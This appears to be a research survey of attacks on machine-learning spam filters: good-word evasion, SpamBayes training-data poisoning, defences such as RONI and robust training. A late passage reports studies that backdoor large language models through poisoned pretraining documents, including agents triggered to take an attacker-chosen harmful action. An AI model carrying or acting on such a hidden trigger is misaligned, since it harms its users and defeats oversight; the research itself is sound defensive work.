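Lowd and Meek proved that when every feature is either present or absent, deciding whether a given feature can ever affect a verdict is NP-complete. But the spammer can ignore most of these features and find a good disguise without working out the whole filter.

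In tests on the Hotmail filters, the method did much better than the proof guarantees. With the 23,000-word dictionary, the median disguise changed 23 words for naive Bayes and 10 for logistic regression. The median disguise changed 14% more words than necessary for naive Bayes and 17% more for logistic regression, and none changed over 50% more. However, the median search took 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression. Restricting the spammer to the 1,000 most common English words reduced this to about 25,000 and 10,000, but the median disguise rose to 34 words for naive Bayes and 12 for logistic regression. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a first pair of messages on opposite sides of the threshold, which were 16% of runs with naive Bayes and 28% with logistic regression.

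*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to many filters that don't simply add up weights, and gave a method that needs fewer queries against those that do. The results apply to features measured on a continuous scale, so they don't directly cover features that record only whether a word is in a message.

### Hiding the verdict and spotting the word list

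Graham-Cumming argued that a filter's owner can trivially defeat an active attack by giving spammers no feedback, for example by suppressing error messages and blocking web bugs. This works for a private filter but not for a public mail service, where, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the spammer can open an account and look in its inbox. Withholding feedback also doesn't protect against guessing.

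Another idea is to make the filter's verdicts unreliable. Lowd and Meek accepted that this would break their own search methods, but thought a spammer could get around it by repeating each test and averaging the results. If the filter reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the majority verdict from three tests is wrong 2.8% of the time, and from five tests less than 1% of the time. The people Ke and colleagues recruited did worse against a noisy filter, but they had too few attempts to repeat many tests. In experiments outside spam filtering, *Output Randomization* (2021) found that an attacker with full knowledge of a model could overcome random noise in its outputs by averaging a few samples.

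The owner could instead reverse verdicts only for messages near the threshold. Lowd and Meek objected that the spammer could then use inconsistent verdicts to identify messages near the threshold, which is the purpose of the search. Either kind of noise also causes mistakes on ordinary mail. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes the same trade-off for a defence that adds noise to each query. The noise must disrupt the attacker's search but be small enough not to change the model's predictions significantly.

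A filter could also look for the attack itself, since a list of unrelated words at the end of an advertisement is easy to recognise. But Lowd and Meek pointed out that the spammer could hide the words in plausible text, either by searching the web for paragraphs that contain many of them or by using a language model to write sentences around them.

### Ignoring good words

Lowd and Meek knew of only one remedy, frequent retraining. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) described another in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. They trained logistic regression filters with no negative weights, so adding a word to a message could never lower its spam score.

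They tested this on two public collections of email from 2006 and 2007, against a spammer who could read the weights. Seven added words got every spam message past ordinary logistic regression on the 2006 mail, and four were enough on the 2007 mail. Added words had no effect on the filters without negative weights. But these filters were less accurate when nobody attacked them. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 mail and from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 mail, where the share of blocked messages that were legitimate rose from 2.6% to 8.8%. Many owners would find that unacceptable because blocking legitimate mail does so much harm.

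Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, saw a similar loss when they removed all good words from a logistic regression filter. Attacks no longer affected it, but it caught at most 72% of spam. They had more success with a filter that sorts a message's words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, and blocks the message if any group looks like spam. They added 500 good words to half of the spam, and set each filter so that 90% of what it blocked was spam. The attack cut the share of spam caught from 98.6% to 56.7% for logistic regression, but only from 96.3% to 92.7% for the new filter. When the spammer knew the new filter's training data and features and added every good word, the filter caught only 74% of spam, and 23% of what it blocked was legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered it defeated for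 practical purposes.

### Retraining on attacked mail

To test retraining, Lowd and Meek divided their 10,000 test messages in half. In one half, they added words picked at random from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message until it passed. If 100 words were not enough, they restored the original message. They then retrained the filters on the old training data and several copies of these messages, and measured the results on the other half.

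Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when attacked with words from the shorter search, and 87% less with words from the longer search. Logistic regression blocked over 99% less with either list. After retraining, the filters under attack blocked between 0.15% less and 1.38% more spam than the original filters did without an attack. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that gave the best results on test data.

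The paper describes no new search for good words against the retrained filters. The experiment shows that a filter can learn to recognise a list of words that spammers keep using, but not how well the filter would work against a spammer who searched again. The list had only 1,000 of the dictionary's 23,000 words, so many good words may have been left, and the first search had taken only 3,000 to 4,000 messages. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that filter owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

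Jorgensen and colleagues confirmed that retraining helps, with the same limitation. Adding ten good words to half of the training spam raised the share of spam that logistic regression caught under the 500-word attack by about a third. But the good words added to the training and test messages came from the same list, and the researchers warned that retraining would work only if spammers kept using words the filter had already seen.

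A stricter procedure would search for new attacks after every round of retraining. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) automated this in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. Their program trains a filter, finds the best disguise for each spam message in the training data, adds the disguised messages to the data and trains again. It stops when it finds no new disguises, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments. They proved that the filter's loss under these attacks on the training messages is then no greater than its loss on the enlarged training set. This holds only if real spammers are no better at finding disguises than the program is.

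Retraining also means that the filter keeps learning from mail that spammers have written, which gives them a way to influence its weights.

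## Attacking the training data instead: the SpamBayes experiments

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how an attacker could use retraining to make a filter block legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words instead of disguising spam. The filter's owner labels these messages as spam, and the next round of training makes the filter count ordinary words as evidence of spam.

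A spammer gains from this if the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that its users switch it off and see all the spam. A company competing for a contract might instead want the filter to send a rival's bid to the customer's spam folder.

Both plans require the attacker to get messages into the training data. Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that trains SpamBayes on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it every week or so. They let the attacker write the body of each message but not choose its headers, and they assumed that every attack message would enter the training data labelled as spam. The messages really are spam, so an owner who checked the labels by hand would find no errors.

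### How SpamBayes learns word scores

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means stronger evidence of spam. It starts from how often the word appears in each kind of training mail:

raw score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and "Eugene" appears in 1 spam message and 20 legitimate ones. Its raw score is 0.05, so it is a good word. The attacker then sends 101 spam messages that mention Eugene. The word now appears in 2% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.83.

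The scores of common words are harder to shift. If "meeting" appears in 200 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, the same attack only raises its score from 0.17 to 0.23. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that rare words are the easiest to poison but are less likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants to block.

SpamBayes then adjusts the raw score, because a word that it has seen only once or twice is weak evidence:

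adjusted score = (s × x + n × raw score) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is a preset score for unknown words, and s sets how much weight the preset score gets. With x at 0.5 and s at 1, a word that appears in one attack message and nowhere else scores 0.75. After ten attack messages it scores 0.95. An attacker therefore needs only a few messages to make the filter treat a name it has never seen as evidence of spam.

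To judge a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent pieces of statistical evidence:

message score = (1 + H − S) / 2

H is the probability that the same number of words with random scores would look at least as legitimate as the message's words do, and S is the probability that they would look at least as much like spam. A message with only good words has an H near 0 and an S near 1, which gives a score near 0. If a message has strong evidence both of being legitimate and of being spam, H and S are both near 0 and the score is near 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

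Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score without changing the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. Nelson and colleagues concluded that the attacker should include every word that the recipient's legitimate mail might contain.

### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows only the recipient's language can send a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tried the 98,568 English words in the Aspell spell-checker and the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet discussions, which included slang and misspellings that Aspell lacked. As a worst case, they simulated messages containing every possible word, which nobody could send in practice.

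They added these messages to 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training data, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They considered the filter unusable at that point.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) repeated the attacks in *The security of machine learning*, using smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages. The attacker again controlled 1% of the training data. The table shows how the filter then labelled new mail.

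| Words in the attack messages | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Legitimate mail labelled unsure | Legitimate mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The attacks made SpamBayes better at catching spam because they raised the scores of words in all kinds of mail. An owner who measured only how much spam got through would think the filter had improved.

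The 1% figure understates the attack's size, since each attack message contains tens of thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that with 204 attack messages, the Usenet version contributed 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message. He had helped describe a similar attack in 2004, and wrote that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since.

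Some damage from poisoned data is unavoidable. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that, in general, an attacker who controls a share β of the training examples can stop a learner from reliably getting its error rate below β/(1 − β). For β = 1%, that limit is about 1%. SpamBayes did far worse. It misjudged 36% of legitimate mail, which is about 18% of all mail when half of it is spam. The comparison is rough because the proof concerns an idealised kind of learning, but it suggests that most of the damage came from how SpamBayes learns.

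### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block a particular message can send far fewer words. To hide a rival's bid, for example, the attacker sends spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. If the bids follow a common template, the attacker can also guess much of the remaining text.

Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and trained SpamBayes on a 5,000-message inbox plus 300 attack messages. They describe the attack messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so the exact strength of the attack is unclear. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the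 time.

The attack works even if the attacker guesses only some of the words, because the spam scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

### Two defences and their limits

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each new message before the filter learns from it. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then compares how well the two classify a set of messages with known labels. If the message causes too many extra mistakes, RONI leaves it out of the training data.

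The first experiment used a test set of 50 messages. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between those values caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

In the larger 2010 tests, RONI again rejected every dictionary attack message, but it also wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary training mail. Without that mail, the filter recognised 95% of legitimate messages, down from 97%, but caught 87% of spam, up from 80%. Barreno and colleagues suspected that some ordinary messages confuse the filter more than they help it.

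RONI was much less effective against focused attacks. The next table shows the share of target messages that the filter still labelled legitimate when attack messages again made up 1% of the training data.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI rejected only 25% of the attack messages. RONI measures harm to mail that the owner already has, but a focused attack targets a message that has not yet arrived.

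An unoptimised version of RONI also made training about 100 times slower. RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam if they resemble legitimate mail more than they resemble older spam, which would delay the filter in learning about them.

The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so Nelson and colleagues hoped that spam would still score higher and that new thresholds could separate the two. They trained the filter on half the data and used the other half to choose the thresholds. Under attack, the adjusted filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, and labelled a moderate amount of it unsure. But even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training data, the filter labelled almost all spam unsure, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

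### How the two kinds of attack differ

| | Test-time attack with good words | Training-time attack on SpamBayes |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training, when sending the spam | Before the next round of training |
| Access the attacker needs | The ability to send mail to the filter; knowing its weights or verdicts helps | A way to get messages into the training data; knowing the recipient's vocabulary helps |
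| What the attack affects | Only the edited message | Later mail that contains the planted words |
| How long it lasts | Each new spam needs its own good words, which work until the weights change | Until the owner removes the attack messages or newer mail outweighs them |
| Resulting error | Spam gets through | The filter blocks legitimate mail |
| Defence | Retraining on disguised spam | Screening mail before training on it |

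A spammer who adds good words can look for a weakness in a finished filter and try again if a message fails, but someone who poisons the training data has to act before the filter is final. In the dictionary attack, the attacker deals with this uncertainty by including nearly every word, which makes the messages very conspicuous.

The defences also conflict. Retraining quickly on the latest spam helps against good-word attacks but gives a poisoner more frequent chances to corrupt the training data. Screening each message carefully to protect that data slows the retraining.

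### The standard taxonomy

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), introduced a way of classifying attacks on learning systems, which they extended in their 2010 paper. It uses three properties:

- Influence: a "causative" attack changes the training data, while an "exploratory" attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the system already makes.
- Type of violation: an "integrity" attack gets harmful input accepted, and an "availability" attack gets legitimate input blocked.
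- Specificity: a "targeted" attack concerns a particular message, and an "indiscriminate" one concerns a broad class of messages.

Good word attacks are exploratory integrity attacks. They count as exploratory even if the spammer guesses the words and never sends a test message. They are targeted if one particular advertisement has to get through, and indiscriminate if any advertisement will do. The dictionary attack is an indiscriminate causative availability attack, and the focused attack is a targeted one.

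An exploratory attack can also violate availability. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large spam campaign, so that error messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail.

In their example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to advertise with the words "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages that say "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two texts contain the same words, so a filter that ignores word order can't tell them apart. If it learns that the harmless version is legitimate, it is likely to let the advertisement through. This attack needs training messages labelled as legitimate, which the attacker could not supply in the SpamBayes experiments.

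Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third type of violation, in which attackers use a system's responses to learn confidential information about its training data. The terms have since changed. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's 2025 taxonomy divides attacks on predictive systems such as spam filters into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

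Before these terms were common, people in the spam-filtering business used "Bayesian poisoning" for both kinds of attack. Graham-Cumming reviewed the resulting dispute in 2006. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little if any effect.

Cloudmark's chief scientist and Postini were partly talking about different things. Cloudmark's chief scientist described spam that passes because it contains innocent words, which is a test-time attack. Postini added that when users correct the filter's mistake, the filter starts to treat the innocent words as signs of spam and to block legitimate mail. This is a training-time attack, though the spammer may not intend it.

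In the mortgage example, retraining brought the genuine letter from a bank in Eugene close to being blocked in the same way.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd measured this effect in 2004, in a report that Graham-Cumming describes. They added common English words to the spam they used for training and testing. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested ignoring common words, or giving a neutral score to any word an attacker could easily guess. This would protect against both kinds of attack, because a neutral word can't help spam pass or cause legitimate mail to be blocked. However, the filter would lose some of its evidence about ordinary mail.

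Retraining a filter on spam that contains good words doesn't always do this much harm. Graham-Cumming pointed to Lowd and Meek's filters, which worked well after such retraining. An ordinary good word attack adds perhaps a hundred words to a message, compared with the 90,000 in the Usenet attack, so it changes far fewer of the filter's scores.

Graham-Cumming separated attempts to get spam delivered ("type I") from attempts to make innocent words look like spam ("type II"). These types classify attacks by goal, so a type I attack can still work by poisoning the training data, as his own experiment did. He sent a filter large numbers of spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, such as "HLAHEJGE". The filter trained itself on everything it received, and it estimated how strongly a word indicated spam from the share of spam messages that contained it. The extra messages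 reduced that share for every real spam word, so more real spam got through.

It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

### Planting a trigger phrase

An attacker can also poison a model's training data so that a chosen phrase fools the model later. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tested this on a model that classifies text as positive or negative. They wanted it to classify any sentence containing "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. To do this, they added 50 negative sentences containing the phrase, labelled as positive, to about 67,000 training examples. The trained model then classified all 100 negative test sentences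 containing the phrase as positive.

Anyone who searched the training data for the phrase would have found these examples, so Wallace and colleagues also made versions without it, replacing its words with others chosen to have a similar effect on training. Fifty of these versions made the attack work 49% of the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. The researchers' detection methods easily found about half of the planted examples, but finding 90% meant inspecting a large part of the training data.

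In a spam filter, such a phrase would work like the passwords that Graham described, except that the spammer would choose the password instead of discovering it. Adding the phrase to spam looks like a good word attack, but the filter is vulnerable only because somebody poisoned its training data. In Barreno and colleagues' terms, this is a causative integrity attack.

A poisoning attack that needs mislabeled examples is harder to arrange than a dictionary attack. Wallace and colleagues noted that some systems learn from unchecked labels, such as users' spam reports. They also cite crude attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, so attackers have tried to exploit training data since Mason's 2008 post.

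Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in large language models, which learn from text that anyone can publish on the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

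These results suggest that a percentage, such as the 1% in the SpamBayes experiments, can be a poor measure of what an attacker needs. But SpamBayes calculates its scores from the shares of messages that contain each word, so more clean messages containing a word do dilute an attack on that word.

In separate tests with a different trigger response, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They did not test whether a trigger would survive the later training that turns a language model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), using smaller models that they trained to carry out tasks on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the text in the first stage of training and kept the later stages clean. The trigger still made the finished models take a harmful action chosen by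 the attacker, more often in the larger ones. Without the trigger, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones and almost never took the harmful action.

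## Training a linear filter for the worst permitted change

Retraining prepares a filter for disguises that spammers have already used or a search program has found. In robust optimisation, the filter's owner instead defines a set of edits in advance and chooses weights that limit the damage from the worst of them.

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that minimise the total loss on the training messages, where the loss is a number that grows as the filter's score gets more wrong. Robust training minimises the total of the worst losses:

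minimise over w: Σᵢ [ the largest loss(w, x, yᵢ) over all versions x in P(xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training message, yᵢ is its label (+1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail), and P(xᵢ) is the set of permitted versions of that message, such as the original with up to 20 words added. Researchers also call this minimax training because the owner minimises the loss that the spammer maximises.

Legitimate senders don't edit their mail to beat a filter, so for a legitimate message P(xᵢ) needs to contain only the message itself. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) writes the objective this way. Some earlier methods let both spam and legitimate mail change, so their filters also guard against edits that nobody has a reason to make.

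Most of this research uses the hinge loss. A message's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold, counted as positive if the verdict is right and negative if it is wrong. The hinge loss is then

max(0, 1 − margin)

The support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear filters, minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the squares of the weights. A message adds nothing to the total hinge loss if its score is on the right side of the threshold by at least 1.

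### Deleting the most useful words

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a filter for an attacker who can delete up to K features from each message. They had in mind spammers who change their wording, as well as keywords such as "hurricane" that disappear from spam when the news changes.

In a linear filter, a word that is present adds yᵢ × (its weight) to the margin. Deleting the word removes that contribution and leaves the others alone. The worst deletion therefore removes the K largest contributions to the correct label:

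worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − margin + s), where s is the sum of the K largest contributions

In "Cheap mortgage now!!!", "cheap" contributes 1.0 and "mortgage" 1.5, and the margin is 1.5. With K = 1, the attacker deletes "mortgage", which lowers the margin to 0 and raises the loss from 0 to 1.

A mortgage advertisement can hardly leave out the word "mortgage", but a spammer can spell it "m0rtgage". If the filter has no weight for that spelling, it no longer detects the feature, though readers still understand the word. The volunteers in Ke and colleagues' experiments preferred this kind of edit.

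### Turning the contest into one minimisation

The worst deletion is easy to find when the weights are fixed, but training keeps changing the weights, which can change the worst deletion. Checking every possibility is impractical because there are about 43 billion ways to delete ten of 57 features.

Globerson and Roweis avoided this with linear programming duality, which turns certain maximisation problems into minimisation problems with the same answer. Duality applies to continuous quantities, so they first allowed the attacker to delete fractions of a word. This doesn't help the attacker, because deleting some set of K whole words is at least as good as any choice that includes fractions.

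The rewritten problem works as follows. Choose any level z, multiply it by K, and add the amount by which each contribution exceeds z:

K × z + Σⱼ max(0, contributionⱼ − z)

The result is never less than s, and at the best choice of z it equals s. Suppose K is 2 and the contributions are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.4, so s is 2.5. Setting z to 1.2 gives 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7, which is more than s. Setting z to 1.0 gives 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, which equals s.

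Both players' problems are now minimisations, so a training program can solve them together. It chooses the weights w, a level zᵢ for each message, and an excess vᵢⱼ for each word j in each message, to

minimise ½ Σⱼ wⱼ² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − marginᵢ + K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ)

subject to vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢ wⱼ xᵢⱼ − zᵢ

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in message i, and C sets how much errors count relative to the penalty on large weights. The problem is a convex quadratic program, so standard software can find its global minimum. But it has roughly one extra variable for every word in every message. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for about 1,000 messages with 1,000 features.

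They later developed a faster method with Teo and Smola, described in a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008). In each round, it finds the worst deletion for each message under the current weights, uses these deletions to improve its estimate of the total worst-case loss, and picks new weights. It needed a few hundred rounds at most. Adversarial training of neural models uses a similar loop but isn't guaranteed to find the best weights.

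### What the spam tests measured

Globerson and Roweis first tested their method on two email collections with small feature sets. The public Spambase collection has 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam, described by 57 features. The other has 5,000 emails from the mailbox of one of the researchers, described by 185 terms. They trained each filter on only 50 messages, chose K using another 200, and tested on 300 more after deleting up to 50 features from each message.

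On Spambase, the robust filter made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even on unaltered mail. On the private collection, it also made fewer errors with up to 20 deletions. With more deletions, both filters did no better than calling every message legitimate, which gives an error rate of about 40%.

These tests were easier than the attack the filter was trained to withstand. The researchers deleted features at random rather than deleting the K most useful ones. They also chose K using messages with the same number of deletions as the test messages.

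The *Dataset Shift* chapter reports a larger experiment, with 4,000 training emails from one person's inbox and 7,500 test emails from three other inboxes. The filters used 206,908 words. An ordinary SVM misclassified 22.8% of the test messages, while the robust filter, with K = 14, misclassified 13.4%. The chance that a random spam message scored higher than a random legitimate one was 90.0% with the SVM and 94.0% with the robust filter.

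Nobody had altered the test messages, so that experiment doesn't show how well the filter resists a spammer. The robust filter probably did better because it relied less on a few words that were informative in the first inbox but not in the others.

### Training for added words

Globerson and Roweis's filter prepares for deletions, and their later chapter acknowledges that spammers also add good words. The same reasoning covers additions with a small change. The worst K additions are the K words with the most negative weights that the message doesn't already contain:

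worst-case loss for spam = max(0, 1 − margin + a), where a is the total size of those K negative weights

If fewer than K of the missing words have negative weights, the spammer adds only those. The duality step still applies, but for each spam message, the absolute values of the missing words' negative weights replace the contributions, and z can't be negative. Legitimate messages keep their ordinary loss, and the result is again a convex quadratic program.

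In the mortgage example, "Eugene" and "Oregon" have weights of −1.0 each. Suppose the owner prepares for K = 2 and limits both weights to −0.5. The table compares the margins, including the margin for the genuine letter from a bank in Eugene that mentions "mortgage", "Eugene" and "Oregon".

| | Good words at −1.0 | Good words at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, unaltered | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Advertisement with both good words | −0.5 | 0.5 |
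| Letter from the bank | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The filter now blocks the doctored advertisement, but the bank's letter has lost the same amount of credit. The letter still passes, though one more word with a weight of 0.6 would now block it, where before it would still have passed.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the mix of mail. The change reduces the total worst-case loss from 1.5 to 1.0 if there is one such letter for each advertisement, but raises it from 1.5 to 2.0 if there are three. With three letters, if only the weights of the two good words can change, their best value is −0.75, and the doctored advertisement then scores exactly 1.0 and passes. Robust training can therefore leave a filter open to the attack it accounts for, if blocking that attack would raise the loss on legitimate mail too much. A real training program could also raise the weight of "cheap", a word the bank's letter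 doesn't contain.

The protection also depends on K. When the weight of every good word is limited to −0.5, a spammer can still get the advertisement through by adding three good words.

Lowd and Meek's figures suggest how much a real filter would have to change. On their scale, the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. To keep it blocked after a spammer added any 20 words, the weights of the 20 strongest good words would have to total less than 1 in magnitude, or under 0.05 each on average. The average good word in their logistic regression filter had a weight of −0.023, which is already small enough, but the strongest had −0.63. Most of the reduction would therefore be in the weights of a few very strong words.

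As K grows, robust training penalizes negative weights more heavily. Fleshman and colleagues' filters are the extreme case, with no negative weights at all, and they are less accurate.

### Why evenly spread weights help

Machine learning researchers usually penalise large weights, which they call regularisation, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The same penalties protect against an attacker, and the right penalty depends on what the attacker can change.

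Suppose that the attacker can change features by fractional amounts, with a total change of at most c. The way to move the score furthest is to spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, which moves the score by c times that weight. Other limits on the attacker lead to other penalties:

| What the attacker's limit c applies to | Most the score can move | Effect of penalising this |
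|---|---|---|
| The total change across all features | c × the largest weight | Weights become more even |
| The change to each feature separately | c × the sum of the weights | Many weights become zero |
| The straight-line distance between the old and new features | c × the square root of the sum of squared weights | Weights shrink, but few become zero |

Weights count by size in this table, regardless of sign.

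Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) that training an SVM with such a penalty is equivalent to solving a robust optimisation problem. In that problem, the attacker has one budget to share among all the training messages and can raise the total loss by at most the amount in the table's middle column. If no choice of weights classifies every training message correctly, at least one message is always misclassified, and the attacker can reach that maximum by using the whole budget on it. The worst-case loss is then the ordinary loss plus the penalty.

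A spammer who wants to change as few words as possible is limited in the total change they can make. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, concluded that training should therefore penalise the filter's largest weight. They tested this on public email from 2007, using 200 words as features and a spammer who knew the weights and could add or remove words. As the number of changed words grew, the filter trained with this penalty lost accuracy more slowly than the other filters tested.

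Suppose a filter's only evidence that a message is legitimate is two words, each with a weight of −1.0. A spammer can close a gap of 1.5 by using both words. If the filter spreads the same total weight over twenty words at −0.1 each, the spammer needs fifteen of them. A genuine letter that contains all twenty words still gets a credit of 2.0, but one that contains only two gets 0.2. Spreading the weight therefore works best when ordinary mail contains many overlapping clues.

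Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) demonstrated this with artificial data in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*. They started with 20 informative features and added two that always gave the correct answer. An ordinary SVM relied almost entirely on those two, and when the researchers deleted both, its error rate was 47.7%, little better than guessing. Their own method, which limits the size of every weight and trains for the worst deletion, had an error rate of 22%, close to the lowest possible without those two features.

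They also allowed for corrupted features, where the attacker chooses which features to damage and random noise replaces their values. With enough overlapping clues, the evidence from undamaged features grows faster than the noise, because random errors partly cancel out. The effects of good words add up instead, because the spammer chooses each one to push the score in the same direction.

In tests on Spambase, Dekel and colleagues removed the features that most helped the correct verdict. Their methods made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM, but did only about as well as Globerson and Roweis's method. Their methods did better on images of handwritten digits, and the researchers attributed this to the greater overlap between features there. They expected spammers to force the replacement of even a robust filter eventually, but later than an ordinary one.

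A filter with evenly spread weights uses every word, so it needs more memory and computing time than one with many zero weights, which matters on a phone. Demontis and colleagues proposed penalizing both the largest weight and the sum of the weights. This made many weights zero, and the filter still resisted attacks reasonably well.

Penalising the largest weight also overstates what a spammer can do with words. If a filter records only whether a word is present, repeating the word has no effect, so a spammer allowed 20 changes can't use them all on one good word. The worst case is the sum of the weights of the 20 strongest good words, but the penalty is based on 20 times the largest weight. This may be one reason the SVM with this penalty did worse in Li and Vorobeychik's 2018 tests than a method that modelled the spammer's edits directly.

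### Predicting what the spammer will do

Minimax training assumes that the spammer's only aim is to make the filter fail. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) argues that this is often too pessimistic. A phisher wants to profit from stolen account details, and that profit does not exactly equal the mail provider's losses.

With K = 20, minimax training assumes that every spammer adds the 20 strongest good words. A real spammer would stop after two if two were enough, and would add none to a message that already passed the filter. The hinge loss makes this worse because it keeps rising with each added word even after the message has passed, when extra words no longer help the spammer. Li and Vorobeychik call such models "overly conservative".

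Brückner and Scheffer instead used a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The filter's owner moves first, choosing the weights that will work best after the spammer responds. The spammer then edits messages, balancing the risk of being blocked against the amount of text changed. If several responses are equally good for the spammer, the owner prepares for the one that harms the filter most.

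Dalvi and colleagues' filter predicted how spammers would respond to the previous filter. The Stackelberg game corrects this weakness by having the spammer respond to the filter actually in use. It also models spammers who send test messages. A game in which both sides move at the same time, such as the one Brückner and colleagues studied, offers no guarantee if the spammer can test the filter before acting.

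The difficulty is that each possible set of weights leads to a new problem for the spammer, which the owner has to solve before judging those weights. Nested problems of this kind are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplified theirs by letting features take any value and requiring the spammer's loss to be smooth and convex. The spammer's best response then has a simple form:

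edited features = original features + τ × w

For a spammer trying to lower the score, τ is negative. The training program now has to find only one number for each message, and standard methods can find a good solution, though not necessarily the best one. But the model assumes that the spammer changes every word with a nonzero weight by a small amount, and a real spammer can't add a fraction of a word to a message.

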